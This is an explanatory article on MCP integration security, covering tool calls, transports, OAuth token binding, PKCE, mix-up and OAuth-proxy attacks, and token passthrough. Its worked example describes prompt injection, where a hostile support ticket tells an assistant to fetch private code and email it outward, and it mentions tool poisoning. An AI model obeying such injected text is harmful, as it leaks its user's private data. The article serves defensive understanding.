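# Security of Model Context Protocol integrations: whose authority tools use, what they can reach and who supplies them

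## How MCP connects a model to tools, and whose authority the tools use

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. A language model on its own only produces text. For it to read a mailbox or change a file in a code repository, the application around it must use another program that has access to that mailbox or repository. MCP sets the format in which the application requests a list of the functions that program offers, known as tools, and then requests an action.

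Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created the protocol and launched it in November 2024. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users at first downloaded servers (the programs that offer the tools) and ran them on their own computers. Companies such as Figma and Supabase now offer MCP servers to their customers. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current revision in July, reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software. This figure doesn't measure the number of users, because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly.

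In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which function runs when the user presses a button. With MCP, the model picks the function and fills in its arguments after reading text that may come from the user, a colleague or a stranger. The function then acts with somebody's credentials, and its code may come from another company. An action can therefore use a person's authority without that person having wanted it.

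Suppose Ana, a developer at a small software firm, has connected her AI assistant to three servers. The mail server, a package by an independent developer that she installed on her laptop, reads and sends messages from her work account. The ticket tracker's vendor runs the tracker server, which gives access to the firm's support tickets. Anyone can submit a ticket through the firm's public support form. The code host runs the code server, which gives access to the firm's private repositories. Ana asks the assistant to summarise the newest ticket and email the summary to her colleague Ben.

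### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The host is the AI application Ana uses. It runs the model, keeps the conversation, asks for the user's consent and enforces security policy. Each MCP client runs inside the host and connects to only one server, so Ana's assistant runs three clients for its three servers. An MCP server offers tools and data, and may be a program on the user's machine or a remote service.

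One of the design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The tracker server receives the arguments of the calls the host sends it, but has no access to Ana's mail or source code. This isolation ends at the host, where results from all three servers go into the model's context, the text the model takes in before it writes its next output. Text from the tracker can therefore influence a call to the mail server, even though the two servers never exchange a message.

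### One tool call from start to finish

The tracker client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a definition contains a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The definition may also include annotations, such as that the tool only reads data or that it can destroy data. The host gives the model the definitions together with Ana's request.

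Each server writes its own tool definitions, so the specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A hostile server can also put instructions to the model in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. A server may offer different tools to callers with different permissions, and it may change its tools over time.

The model now chooses. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own reading of the context. Here it settles on a tool called `get_ticket` and supplies a ticket number. The client turns that choice into a message in JSON-RPC, a convention by which one program asks another to run a function and return the result:

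```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4127" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAssistant", "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
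}
```

This message doesn't name Ana. The `clientInfo` field identifies the application, which fills in the field itself. The server needs a credential outside the message body to identify the person it is acting for.

The server runs its function and returns a result under the same `id`, with the text of the ticket and a flag for whether the call failed. The client passes the result to the host, which adds the ticket to the model's context. The model writes its summary and selects `send_mail`, and the same steps repeat through the mail client. A server can also respond to a call by asking for something it needs first, such as confirmation from the user. The client then collects the answer and sends it with a repeat of the call. Clients should also show error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. The model may therefore act on anything a server returns, including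 error messages.

Ana could step in at several points, but the protocol does not guarantee her the chance. Under Model Context Protocol's rules, a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent data from leaking. In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It is hard to see what sanitising would remove in the tracker's case, since the server exists to pass on what customers write.

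### Local and remote servers

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that messages have the same meaning on every transport, or method of carrying messages. The choice of transport still matters a great deal for security, because it usually determines where the server's code runs.

Ana's mail server uses the transport called stdio. The client starts the server as a child process, and the two exchange one line of JSON at a time over the server's standard input and output. The operating system normally runs the server under Ana's account, so unless the host or the system confines it, the server can open any file that Ana can, including keys and documents unrelated to mail. The host also passes it environment variables, which are named values that often contain passwords and keys. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs stdio servers to take their credentials from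 the environment. Even if the tool list contains only `send_mail`, the server could read the disk and open network connections without any tool call.

The tracker server is remote and uses Streamable HTTP. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) defines this transport, in which the server is an independent process with a single web address and the client sends each message as a separate HTTP request to that address. A remote server has no direct access to Ana's disk and receives what the host sends. But the vendor holds data for many customers in one place, so a single fault can expose every customer's data, and the vendor can replace the server's code without anything changing on Ana's laptop.

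Some servers run on the user's machine but use HTTP. These need protection against DNS rebinding, in which a hostile website changes the address behind its own domain name so that the visitor's browser sends requests to a program on the visitor's computer. The specification therefore requires HTTP servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a browser request came from, and recommends that local ones accept connections only from the same machine.

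Until this year, a remote server could open a session when a client first connected and issue an identifier for the client to repeat in later requests. The 2026-07-28 revision removed both the opening handshake and the session, according to the release candidate announcement in May (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any copy of a server can now answer any request, and each request must include everything the server needs to evaluate it.

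### How OAuth grants access

MCP adopts OAuth for remote servers. OAuth is a family of standards that lets a user give a program access to an account at a service without giving it the password. It has four roles. Ana, the user, is the resource owner. The MCP client is the OAuth client. The MCP server is the resource server, which holds what the client requests. Ana signs in and approves the client's access at the authorization server, which then issues access tokens, the credentials that the resource server accepts. The same company may run both the authorization server and the MCP server, or different organisations may run them.

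When Ana first connects the tracker, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The client calls the tracker server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. It passes along its own identifier, the permissions it wants and the address of the MCP server at which it means to use the token.
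3. Ana signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with an authorization code, a short-lived value that the tracker itself would not accept.
4. The client trades the code for an access token in a direct request to the authorization server, and attaches the token to every later call.

Passing a code through the browser instead of the token keeps the token out of the browser's address bar and history. For the identifier in step 2, a client can register itself on the spot (Dynamic Client Registration, or DCR), use the address of a web document that describes it (a Client ID Metadata Document, or CIMD), or use an identifier that the two sides arranged beforehand.

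The most important limits on a token are its scopes and its audience. A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`. The audience is the service for which the authorization server issued the token, so the tracker server must reject a token issued for the code server. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask Ana for a token that includes it. Anyone who holds an access token can use it within these limits.

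A valid token shows that Ana approved this client for these scopes, but not whether a particular call came from her request or from a sentence in a ticket. The flow above covers only the path from the client to the MCP server. Many servers also call another service, known as an upstream service, and need another credential there. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) counts users, hosts, clients, MCP servers, authorization servers and downstream systems among the parties to a typical deployment. Tabata argues that the trust relationships between them need to be explicit and verifiable because they cross organisational boundaries.

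OAuth authorization is optional in MCP. HTTP implementations that support authorization SHOULD follow MCP's OAuth scheme, but a remote server that requires no credential still conforms to the protocol.

The rules have also changed quickly. The March 2025 change list includes the OAuth framework as an addition (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which implies that the original revision had none. Three months later, the protocol reclassified MCP servers as resource servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to the OAuth specialist Aaron Parecki (2025), this meant servers were no longer responsible for authenticating users and issuing tokens. The next row of the table is based on Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) and its November authorization text, and the last row is based on Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*.

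| Revision | Authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No general framework, to judge by the next revision's change list |
| 2025-03-26 | Adds a framework built on OAuth 2.1 |
| 2025-06-18 | Leaves tokens and sign-in to an authorization server; clients must state which server a token is for |
| 2025-11-25 | Recommends CIMD and keeps DCR as an option; lets clients find authorization servers through OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth |
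| 2026-07-28 | Deprecates DCR; clients must check the issuer's name when a sign-in response includes it, and must not reuse client credentials at another authorization server |

Tabata considers the latest changes clarifications of established OAuth practice rather than fundamentally new concepts. Deployed software lags behind the specification. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (January 2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than its successor, so the current requirements are poor evidence of what a given server does.

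### Principals, confused deputies and prompt injection

In security, a principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority an action takes place. When the tracker client presents the token that Ana approved, Ana is the principal. If the firm's administrator had instead set up one shared account for everybody, the firm would be the principal, and the tracker's logs would show the same account no matter who made the request.

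Tool authority is the set of actions that a call can carry out with the credentials and code behind it. The tool's description does not limit these actions. For example, the credential behind `send_mail` may also allow deleting messages or setting up forwarding. Data reach is the data that a call can read and the places it can send data. `get_ticket` reads tickets and returns them to the host, while `send_mail` can send text to any email address. A host that offers the model both tools has a greater data reach than either server alone, because the model can read a ticket with one tool and email its contents with the other.

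A program that gets its authority from one person and its requests from another can be made to misuse that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and illustrated it with a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write there.

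The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy traced the fault to two facts: the compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's rights, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. The staff added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use that capability, not its own authority over the system directory, to write the file.

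An MCP server can have the same problem as the compiler. If the tracker server reaches its database through one powerful account and returns any ticket a caller requests without checking that caller's rights, one firm could read another firm's tickets even if the model works as intended.

Prompt injection can also make the assistant a confused deputy. In this attack, the model follows text in the data it reads as an instruction. A language model receives Ana's request, the tool descriptions and the ticket as one sequence of text. It has learned in training which parts to follow, and no separate mechanism in the model enforces the distinction. An outsider can therefore write a ticket that asks the assistant to fetch a file from a private repository and email its contents to an outside address. If the model complies, the code client sends a valid token with the right audience and a sufficient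 scope, and the mail server sends the email from Ana's own account. Every credential check passes, and the outsider doesn't need access to the repository.

Hardy's remedy applies only partly here. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the user, so they could have tied it to the user's rights. A model's output does not reliably show which sentence in the context led to a call, and Ana may well want her assistant to read code and send mail on another day. Narrower credentials limit what an injected instruction can do, but they cannot separate wanted from unwanted calls among those they still allow.

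### Five questions for Ana's assistant

The tracker and code servers identify the caller by the token. The local mail server has no token to check and serves the process that started it. The protocol does not cover how the assistant knows that Ana is at the keyboard. Model Context Protocol calls this a concern of the host where it defines the scope of one of its interest groups.

What a call to the code server may do depends on the scopes that Ana approved. A token that can only read repositories does less harm if misused than one that can also change them. For the mail server, what a call may do depends on what her mail credential allows and on what else the process can do under her account.

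The tracker brings in text from strangers, the code server holds private material, and the mail server can send messages outside. Each connection is reasonable on its own, but with all three in place, the hostile ticket can get the private material sent out.

Two of the three servers come from vendors the firm already does business with, and the third comes from a developer Ana has never met. A server's name doesn't establish who supplied it because, according to the specification, two servers may use the same name. The project has left proof of a server's identity and origin to its separate work on registries.

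Ana can stop the assistant from calling the tracker by removing it from the assistant's settings, but a copy of the token elsewhere may keep working until it expires or the authorization server revokes it. To withdraw the mail server's access, she has to uninstall the package and also have her mail provider cancel the credential, because uninstalling doesn't take back anything the program has already copied.

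## How the specification ties a token to a user, a client and a server

Each call to the tracker arrives with an access token. From it, the tracker server has to establish which person approved the access, which application is calling and whether the authorization server issued the token for the tracker at all. Principal binding is the set of checks that tie a credential or a call to the right user, client and server. If Ana's token is in a readable format, its contents might look like this:

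```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "sub": "ana-4410",
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "aud": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1791370800
}
```

Here `sub` identifies Ana's account, `client_id` identifies her assistant, and `aud` identifies the tracker server as the token's audience. `iss` identifies the authorization server that issued the token, and `exp` is its expiry time. A digital signature lets the tracker server detect changes to any of these fields. Some authorization servers issue random strings as tokens instead, so the MCP server has to query the authorization server for the same information.

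A signature does not help if a field was already wrong when the token was issued, for example because another program requested the token while posing as Ana's assistant. Most checks therefore happen before the token is issued. The flow below assumes that Ana approves each server herself. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an MCP extension, her employer's identity provider instead decides which servers staff may use.

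### Finding the authorization server

The assistant has never connected to the tracker before, so its client sends a request without a token. The server refuses with the HTTP status code 401 and tells the client where to look next:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="tickets:read"
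```

The address leads to the server's protected resource metadata, a short JSON document. Jones, Hunt and Parecki's *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (RFC 9728) defines its format. If the header is missing, the client tries standard locations on the same server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026). The document gives the MCP server's address in its `resource` field and lists at least one authorization server.

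The client must compare `resource` with the address it sent its first request to, and discard the document if the two differ. Without this comparison, an attacker could publish a document in the tracker's name that points to an authorization server the attacker chose.

Next, the client fetches the authorization server's metadata, which contains the addresses for signing in and for obtaining tokens. The `issuer` field in this document must match the address the client used to build its request. In the Model Context Protocol specification's example, the client must reject a document from `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` as its issuer. The client keeps the issuer value for a later check.

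These comparisons show that each document belongs to the address it came from, but not that Ana connected to the right address. If she pasted a lookalike tracker's address, that server would name its own authorization server and every comparison would succeed. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, argues that discovery keeps the assistant from being "socially engineered into using the wrong one". Jones and colleagues are more cautious. They leave the secure choice of an authorization server out of scope for the general case and warn that a wrong choice may let an attacker sit undetected between the client and the genuine authorization server. Their caution seems right, because the document that names the authorization server comes from the same server that may be fraudulent.

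Discovery also makes the client fetch addresses supplied by an unfamiliar server. If the client runs in a data centre, a hostile MCP server can give it an internal address, such as the one from which cloud machines obtain their credentials, in an attack called server-side request forgery. Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that such clients require HTTPS, block private address ranges and apply the same rules to redirects.

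### Registering the client

Before opening the sign-in page, the client needs an identifier that the authorization server will accept. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three methods, listed here in the order clients should try them.

| Method | How the client gets its identifier | What supports the identifier | If the MCP server changes its authorization server |
|---|---|---|---|
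| Pre-registration | A developer or user registers the client beforehand | An earlier arrangement between the two sides | The client should report an error |
| CIMD | The developer publishes a document, and its web address becomes the identifier | Control of a web domain | The same identifier still works |
| DCR (deprecated) | The client sends a description of itself and receives a new identifier | Usually only the client's own description | The client must register again |

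Pre-registration suits an assistant and a server from the same vendor, but most MCP clients and servers have no earlier relationship. CIMD is designed for them. The document behind the identifier looks like this, with optional fields left out:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "client_name": "Example MCP Client",
  "redirect_uris": [
    "http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback",
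    "http://localhost:3000/callback"
  ]
}
```

A redirect URI is an address to which the authorization server may send the browser, with the authorization code, after Ana approves. When the authorization server receives a web address as an identifier, it fetches the document there and checks that `client_id` matches the address exactly and that the document lists the redirect URI in the client's request. It may then apply its own policy on which domains to accept. The proposal that introduced CIMD, on Model Context Protocol's site, states the principle as "Trust flows from the client's domain, not prior registration". Because the authorization server fetches an address supplied by an unknown client, it needs the same protection against request forgery as the client does.

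With DCR, anyone can create a new identifier under any name, and the authorization server must keep a record of it. Dissanayaka points out that this scales poorly when many short-lived clients register. The 2026-07-28 revision keeps DCR for authorization servers that don't support CIMD. Clients that still use it must now declare whether they are native or web applications, because some authorization servers treat undeclared clients as web applications and may reject redirects to the user's own machine.

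A client must store credentials from pre-registration or DCR under the name of the issuer they belong to and must not use them with any other issuer. Otherwise, a compromised MCP server could change its metadata to name an attacker's authorization server, which could then collect the secret the client uses with the genuine one.

### The authorization request and PKCE

The client now opens Ana's browser at an address such as the following, shown here with line breaks and without the usual encoding:

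```
https://login.tracker.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=tickets:read
  &resource=https://mcp.tracker.example
  &state=Zk3vQ9xT7LwB
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The client requests the `scope` given in the 401 response or, if there is none, every scope listed in the server's metadata. In the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the server's operator writes it, so a long list leads to a token with broad permissions.

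`resource` is the address of the MCP server where the client will use the token. `state` is a random value that the authorization server returns unchanged, and clients should discard any response that doesn't contain the same value. Without this check, an attacker could sign in to their own account and get Ana's browser to deliver the resulting code to her assistant. The assistant would then work in the attacker's account, and the attacker could read whatever Ana stored there.

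The last two parameters belong to Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which makes a stolen authorization code useless to the thief. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) describes the attack that PKCE addresses and reports that it has occurred in practice. A malicious app on a phone registers for the same type of address as a genuine app, so the operating system may give it the authorization code meant for the genuine app. Every copy of the genuine app has the same client identifier, so the malicious app can exchange the code for a token.

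PKCE prevents this in five steps:

1. For each authorization request, the client generates a new random secret, the code verifier. The recommended method is to take 32 random bytes and write them as 43 characters that are safe to use in a web address.
2. The client computes the code challenge from the verifier and sends only the challenge through the browser.
3. The authorization server stores the challenge with the authorization code that it issues.
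4. The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server in a direct, encrypted request.
5. The authorization server computes the challenge again from this verifier. It issues a token only if the result equals the stored challenge.

The method called S256 computes the challenge as

```
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(ASCII(code_verifier)))
```

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length value that is impractical to reverse. BASE64URL writes that value in characters that are safe to use in a URL. In the standard's worked example, the verifier `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk` produces the challenge in the request above. A thief who has seen both the code and the challenge would still have to guess the verifier from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

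The standard also defines a "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself. This method stops a thief who sees only the response, but not one who can also read the request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires clients to use S256 whenever they technically can. Clients must also refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata lists no PKCE methods. As Sakimura and colleagues explain, a server without PKCE support ignores the extra parameters. The client would receive its token as usual and have no sign that a thief could have redeemed the same code.

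### Why localhost does not identify a program

PKCE establishes that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the request, but not which program that is. For a client that runs as a website, the redirect URI identifies the client, because it lies on the client's own domain and only that site receives the code. Ana's assistant is a desktop application, so it opens a port on her laptop and waits for the browser to deliver the code there. Its redirect URI uses `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`, which mean "this computer" on every computer. Any program on the laptop can listen on a free port, so this URI does not identify the assistant.

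Suppose a malicious program on Ana's laptop starts an authorization request with the assistant's CIMD address as its identifier and listens on port 3000. The authorization server fetches the genuine document, finds the redirect URI on the list and shows Ana the assistant's real name. If she approves, the malicious program receives the code and can redeem it, because it generated the verifier.

The other registration methods do not solve this problem. With pre-registration, every copy of a desktop application normally has the same identifier, and Sakimura and colleagues warn that secrets shipped inside an application cannot be considered confidential. With DCR, the malicious program can register under the assistant's name. Dissanayaka points out that CIMD identifies a client but does not authenticate a specific running copy of it.

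Model Context Protocol states that CIMD cannot prevent `localhost` impersonation by itself. It requires authorization servers to display the hostname of the redirect URI and recommends an additional warning when the client lists only `localhost` addresses. The hostname doesn't help Ana distinguish the genuine assistant from an impostor, because both would receive the code on her own laptop. Authorization servers may also require further proof of which software is making the request, called attestation, but the specification doesn't prescribe a method.

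### Checking which authorization server answered

Ana's assistant uses a different authorization server for almost every remote MCP server, which exposes it to what Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, call mix-up attacks. Their standard, RFC 9207, addresses the case in which one of the authorization servers is under an attacker's control. Suppose Ana adds a weather server whose operator is dishonest and also runs its authorization server. An attack could then run as follows:

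1. The client records the weather service's authorization server for this exchange and opens Ana's browser there.
2. That server immediately redirects the browser to the code host's authorization server. It passes on the assistant's identifier, `state` and PKCE challenge, but requests access to the code server.
3. Ana approves on the code host's genuine page, or the code host remembers an earlier approval and shows her nothing.
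4. The code host sends an authorization code to the assistant's redirect URI.
5. The client's record still points to the weather service, so the client sends the code and the PKCE verifier there.
6. The operator redeems both at the code host and receives a token for Ana's repositories.

PKCE does not prevent this, because the client itself sends the verifier. CIMD makes one part of the attack easier, because the assistant uses the same identifier at every authorization server and the operator already knows it.

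RFC 9207 adds the issuer's name to the response as a parameter called `iss`. In step 4, the code host's response would carry the code host's name. The client recorded the weather service's name from the validated metadata, so it finds a mismatch and rejects the response before sending the code anywhere. It must compare the two names character by character, without first normalizing capitalization or trailing slashes.

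Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain that the parameter needs no signature because an attacker who could alter the response on its way to the client would already have the code and wouldn't need a mix-up attack. They cite a formal analysis of OAuth that proved the parameter effective.

Under the 2026-07-28 revision, clients MUST compare `iss` whenever a response includes it, but for authorization servers, including it is only a SHOULD. If `iss` is missing, the client rejects the response only if the metadata on record declares support for the parameter. In a mix-up attack, the attacker supplies that metadata and will not declare support. The protection therefore depends on whether the honest authorization server sends `iss`. Dissanayaka writes that the new client requirement "slams the door" on the attack, which overstates the protection as long as some honest servers omit `iss`. The Model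 Context Protocol project expects a future revision to require authorization servers to include it.

### The token exchange and the audience check

If the issuer matches, the client sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` address to the authorization server and receives the access token. On every later request, the tracker must confirm that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the tracker.

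Without the audience check, a hostile MCP server could use the tokens it receives at other services. In the attack Jones and colleagues describe, the hostile server refuses the client's first request and asks for a scope that a legitimate server uses. The client obtains a token with that scope and sends it to the hostile server, which then presents it to the legitimate one. This works if both servers trust the same authorization server and the token has no audience. With the `resource` parameter, the token's audience is the hostile server, so the legitimate server rejects it.

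*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines the `resource` parameter. It advises clients to use a specific address, including the part that identifies the customer if several customers share a host. Otherwise, one customer could use a token to reach another customer's resources. It also discourages tokens with several audiences, because each recipient can use such a token at the others.

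MCP clients must always send `resource`, but RFC 8707 only recommends (SHOULD) that authorization servers restrict the token to that resource. If an authorization server ignores the parameter, the MCP server has to reject its tokens or find another way to verify that they were issued for it. A hurried developer may turn the check off instead. The client may not notice that the parameter was ignored, because the standard token response does not confirm the audience. A draft by McGuinness and Hanson (2026), *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, would add that confirmation, but MCP does not require it.

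The table lists the checks, the two things that each one ties together and an attack that can succeed without it.

| Check | What it ties together | Attack without it |
|---|---|---|
| `resource` in the metadata equals the address contacted | Metadata document and MCP server | An attacker's document in a genuine server's name sends the client to the wrong authorization server |
| `issuer` in the metadata equals the address queried | Metadata document and authorization server | An attacker's authorization server passes under an honest one's name |
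| Client credentials stored by issuer | Client credentials and authorization server | The client sends its secret to an attacker's authorization server |
| Exact match of the redirect URI | Client identifier and the address that receives the code | The code goes to an attacker's website |
| `state` | Response and the request that the client started | The user's client ends up in the attacker's account |
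| PKCE | Authorization code and the program that requested it | A thief redeems an intercepted code |
| `iss` in the response | Response and the authorization server the client chose | Mix-up: the client sends an honest server's code to an attacker |
| Audience | Access token and MCP server | One server uses the token at another |
| Consent for each client | User's approval and MCP client | A new client benefits from approval given to another |

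### The confused deputy in an OAuth proxy

Consent for each client matters when an MCP server sits between its clients and an upstream service. Suppose Ana's firm keeps its documents with a large storage company, and a small vendor offers an MCP server that lets assistants read them. The storage company doesn't offer DCR, so the vendor registered its server there once, by hand, and received one fixed client identifier. The server uses this identifier for all users and their assistants. It also runs its own authorization service, where MCP clients can register through DCR.

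Model Context Protocol describes an attack on such a proxy. In this case, it would run as follows:

1. Ana connects her assistant to the document server in the normal way. The document server sends her browser to the storage company, where she signs in and approves access for the document server's fixed identifier.
2. The storage company sets a cookie in her browser to remember this approval.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the document server, with a redirect URI on the attacker's website, and receives a new identifier.
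4. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
5. Ana clicks the link. The document server forwards her browser to the storage company under the same fixed identifier as before.
6. The storage company finds its cookie, skips the consent page and sends the browser back to the document server with a code.
7. The document server completes the request by sending an authorization code of its own to the attacker's website.
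8. The attacker exchanges this code for an access token and reads the firm's documents through the document server with Ana's access.

The checks from the walk-through do not stop this attack, because the redirect URI matches the one the attacker registered, the attacker's client generated the PKCE verifier and the `state` value, and the token's audience is the document server, where the attacker uses it. The fault is the same as in Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority for a user's request. Ana approved the document server for use with her assistant, but the document server used that approval for a client she had never heard of.

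To prevent the attack, the document server must keep its own list of the clients that each user has approved and check it before forwarding anyone to the storage company. At step 5, it would look up Ana and the new client, find no approval and show a consent page. The page must give the client's name, the permissions it wants at the storage company and the redirect URI. Ana, who only clicked a link, sees a request to send access to an unfamiliar website and can refuse it. If she does, the document server does not forward her to the storage company, so the storage company's cookie is never used.

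If the document server remembers approvals in a cookie, the cookie must name the client, because a record showing only that the user has consented would let the attacker's client through. The consent page must not load inside another site's frame, where an attacker could trick Ana into clicking the approval button. The document server also uses its own `state` value when it redirects Ana's browser to the storage company, and it must not store that value in her browser before she approves. If it did, an attacker could craft a link that skips the consent page, and her browser would still return with a matching value.

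Per-client consent still protects Ana only if she reads the consent page, and the attacker can register the new client under her assistant's name. The redirect URI is harder to disguise. Model Context Protocol notes that the attack still applies to proxies that support Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), even though the current revision deprecates DCR. Switching to Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) may not be enough, because an attacker can publish a metadata document as easily as register a client, but it would at least give the proxy a domain to judge.

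### Token passthrough

The document server should hold two tokens for Ana, one that it receives from her assistant and one that it presents to the storage company. Some developers avoid the second token by forwarding the first one unchanged, a practice called token passthrough, which MCP forbids.

Suppose, for example, that the tracker server fetches tickets from the vendor's older ticket service by forwarding Ana's token, and that both accept any unexpired token from the vendor's authorization server. The tracker server's developers have limited how many tickets a user can read per hour and have left out any tool that deletes tickets. An attacker who finds Ana's token in one of the tracker server's logs can bypass both restrictions by sending it directly to the ticket service. The attacker can then delete tickets if Ana's account and the token's scopes allow it.

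Conversely, a token that the authorization server issued to the vendor's phone app works at the tracker server, so a thief who steals it can use the tracker server to extract data. The ticket service may record these requests under the phone app's identity even though they came through the tracker server, which makes the theft harder to investigate.

If the tracker server and the ticket service both checked each token's audience, passthrough would fail because the ticket service would reject a token issued for the tracker server. Passthrough works only if one of the services accepts tokens meant for the other, or if the authorization server issued a token for both. Under MCP's rules, the tracker server acts as an OAuth client of the ticket service and obtains a separate token for that service. A thief could still use Ana's stolen token at the tracker server until it expires, but not at the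 ticket service.

### Where these checks do not apply

The 2026-07-28 revision does not make OAuth mandatory, contrary to some press reports. The requirements in its authorization text begin with "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", and those for HTTP apply "when supported". The mistake is understandable because the rest of the text contains dozens of MUSTs. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, lists several in its article on the revision. One is that MCP servers MUST publish protected resource metadata, which applies only to servers that implement MCP's authorization.

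The scheme does not cover local servers that use stdio, because they take their credentials from the environment. Ana's mail server has no audience or issuer to check when the host calls it, and any program that obtains the server's password or key can use it for anything the mail provider allows.

A remote server that performs every check will still accept a stolen access token until it expires, because the server can't distinguish the thief's requests from the assistant's. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens.

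The checks also do not show whether Ana wanted a particular call, as the hostile ticket illustrated. Dissanayaka points out that the user consents once, when granting access through OAuth, but the assistant may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Dissanayaka makes the agent layer, which in MCP means mainly the host, responsible for checking whether the user still wants the action.

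## How authority passes between organisations, services and successive calls

So far, Ana has approved each server herself. If her employer prefers to decide centrally, it can use Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), which became stable in June 2026. Authority then passes from the firm to the assistant to the tracker without any approval from Ana. Some MCP servers pass it on again when they call another company's service. Since July, servers also have to carry authority from one call to the next without a protocol session.

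### From the employer's sign-in to an access token

EMA relies on the firm's identity provider, the service through which staff sign in to their work applications. If both the assistant and the tracker already accept sign-ins from that provider, it can vouch for Ana to the tracker's authorization server. It does so with a short signed document called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the format, but it is a working draft and may still change.

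For Ana, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through the firm's identity provider. The client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in and to which application.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG for the tracker's authorization server.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on Ana's group or role. It then returns an ID-JAG, possibly with fewer scopes than the client requested, or an error.
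4. The client presents the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorization server and receives an access token.
5. The client calls the tracker server with the access token, as in the ordinary flow.

The ID-JAG in step 3 might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.anasfirm.example",
  "sub": "U019488",
  "email": "ana@anasfirm.example",
  "aud": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
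  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a3",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

Here the issuer is Ana's employer, and the audience is the tracker's authorization server. The tracker server itself appears only under `resource` and would not accept this document as an access token.

The draft recommends the flow only for confidential clients, which can keep a credential secret. An assistant that runs entirely on the desktop can't do this, so Ana's assistant qualifies only if the vendor keeps the credentials on its own servers. Other clients should use the ordinary flow with its consent screen.

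Okta was the only supported identity provider at launch. The Model Context Protocol project listed Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase among the server vendors. EMA does not cover Ana's local mail server or remote servers that require no sign-in.

### What each party must validate

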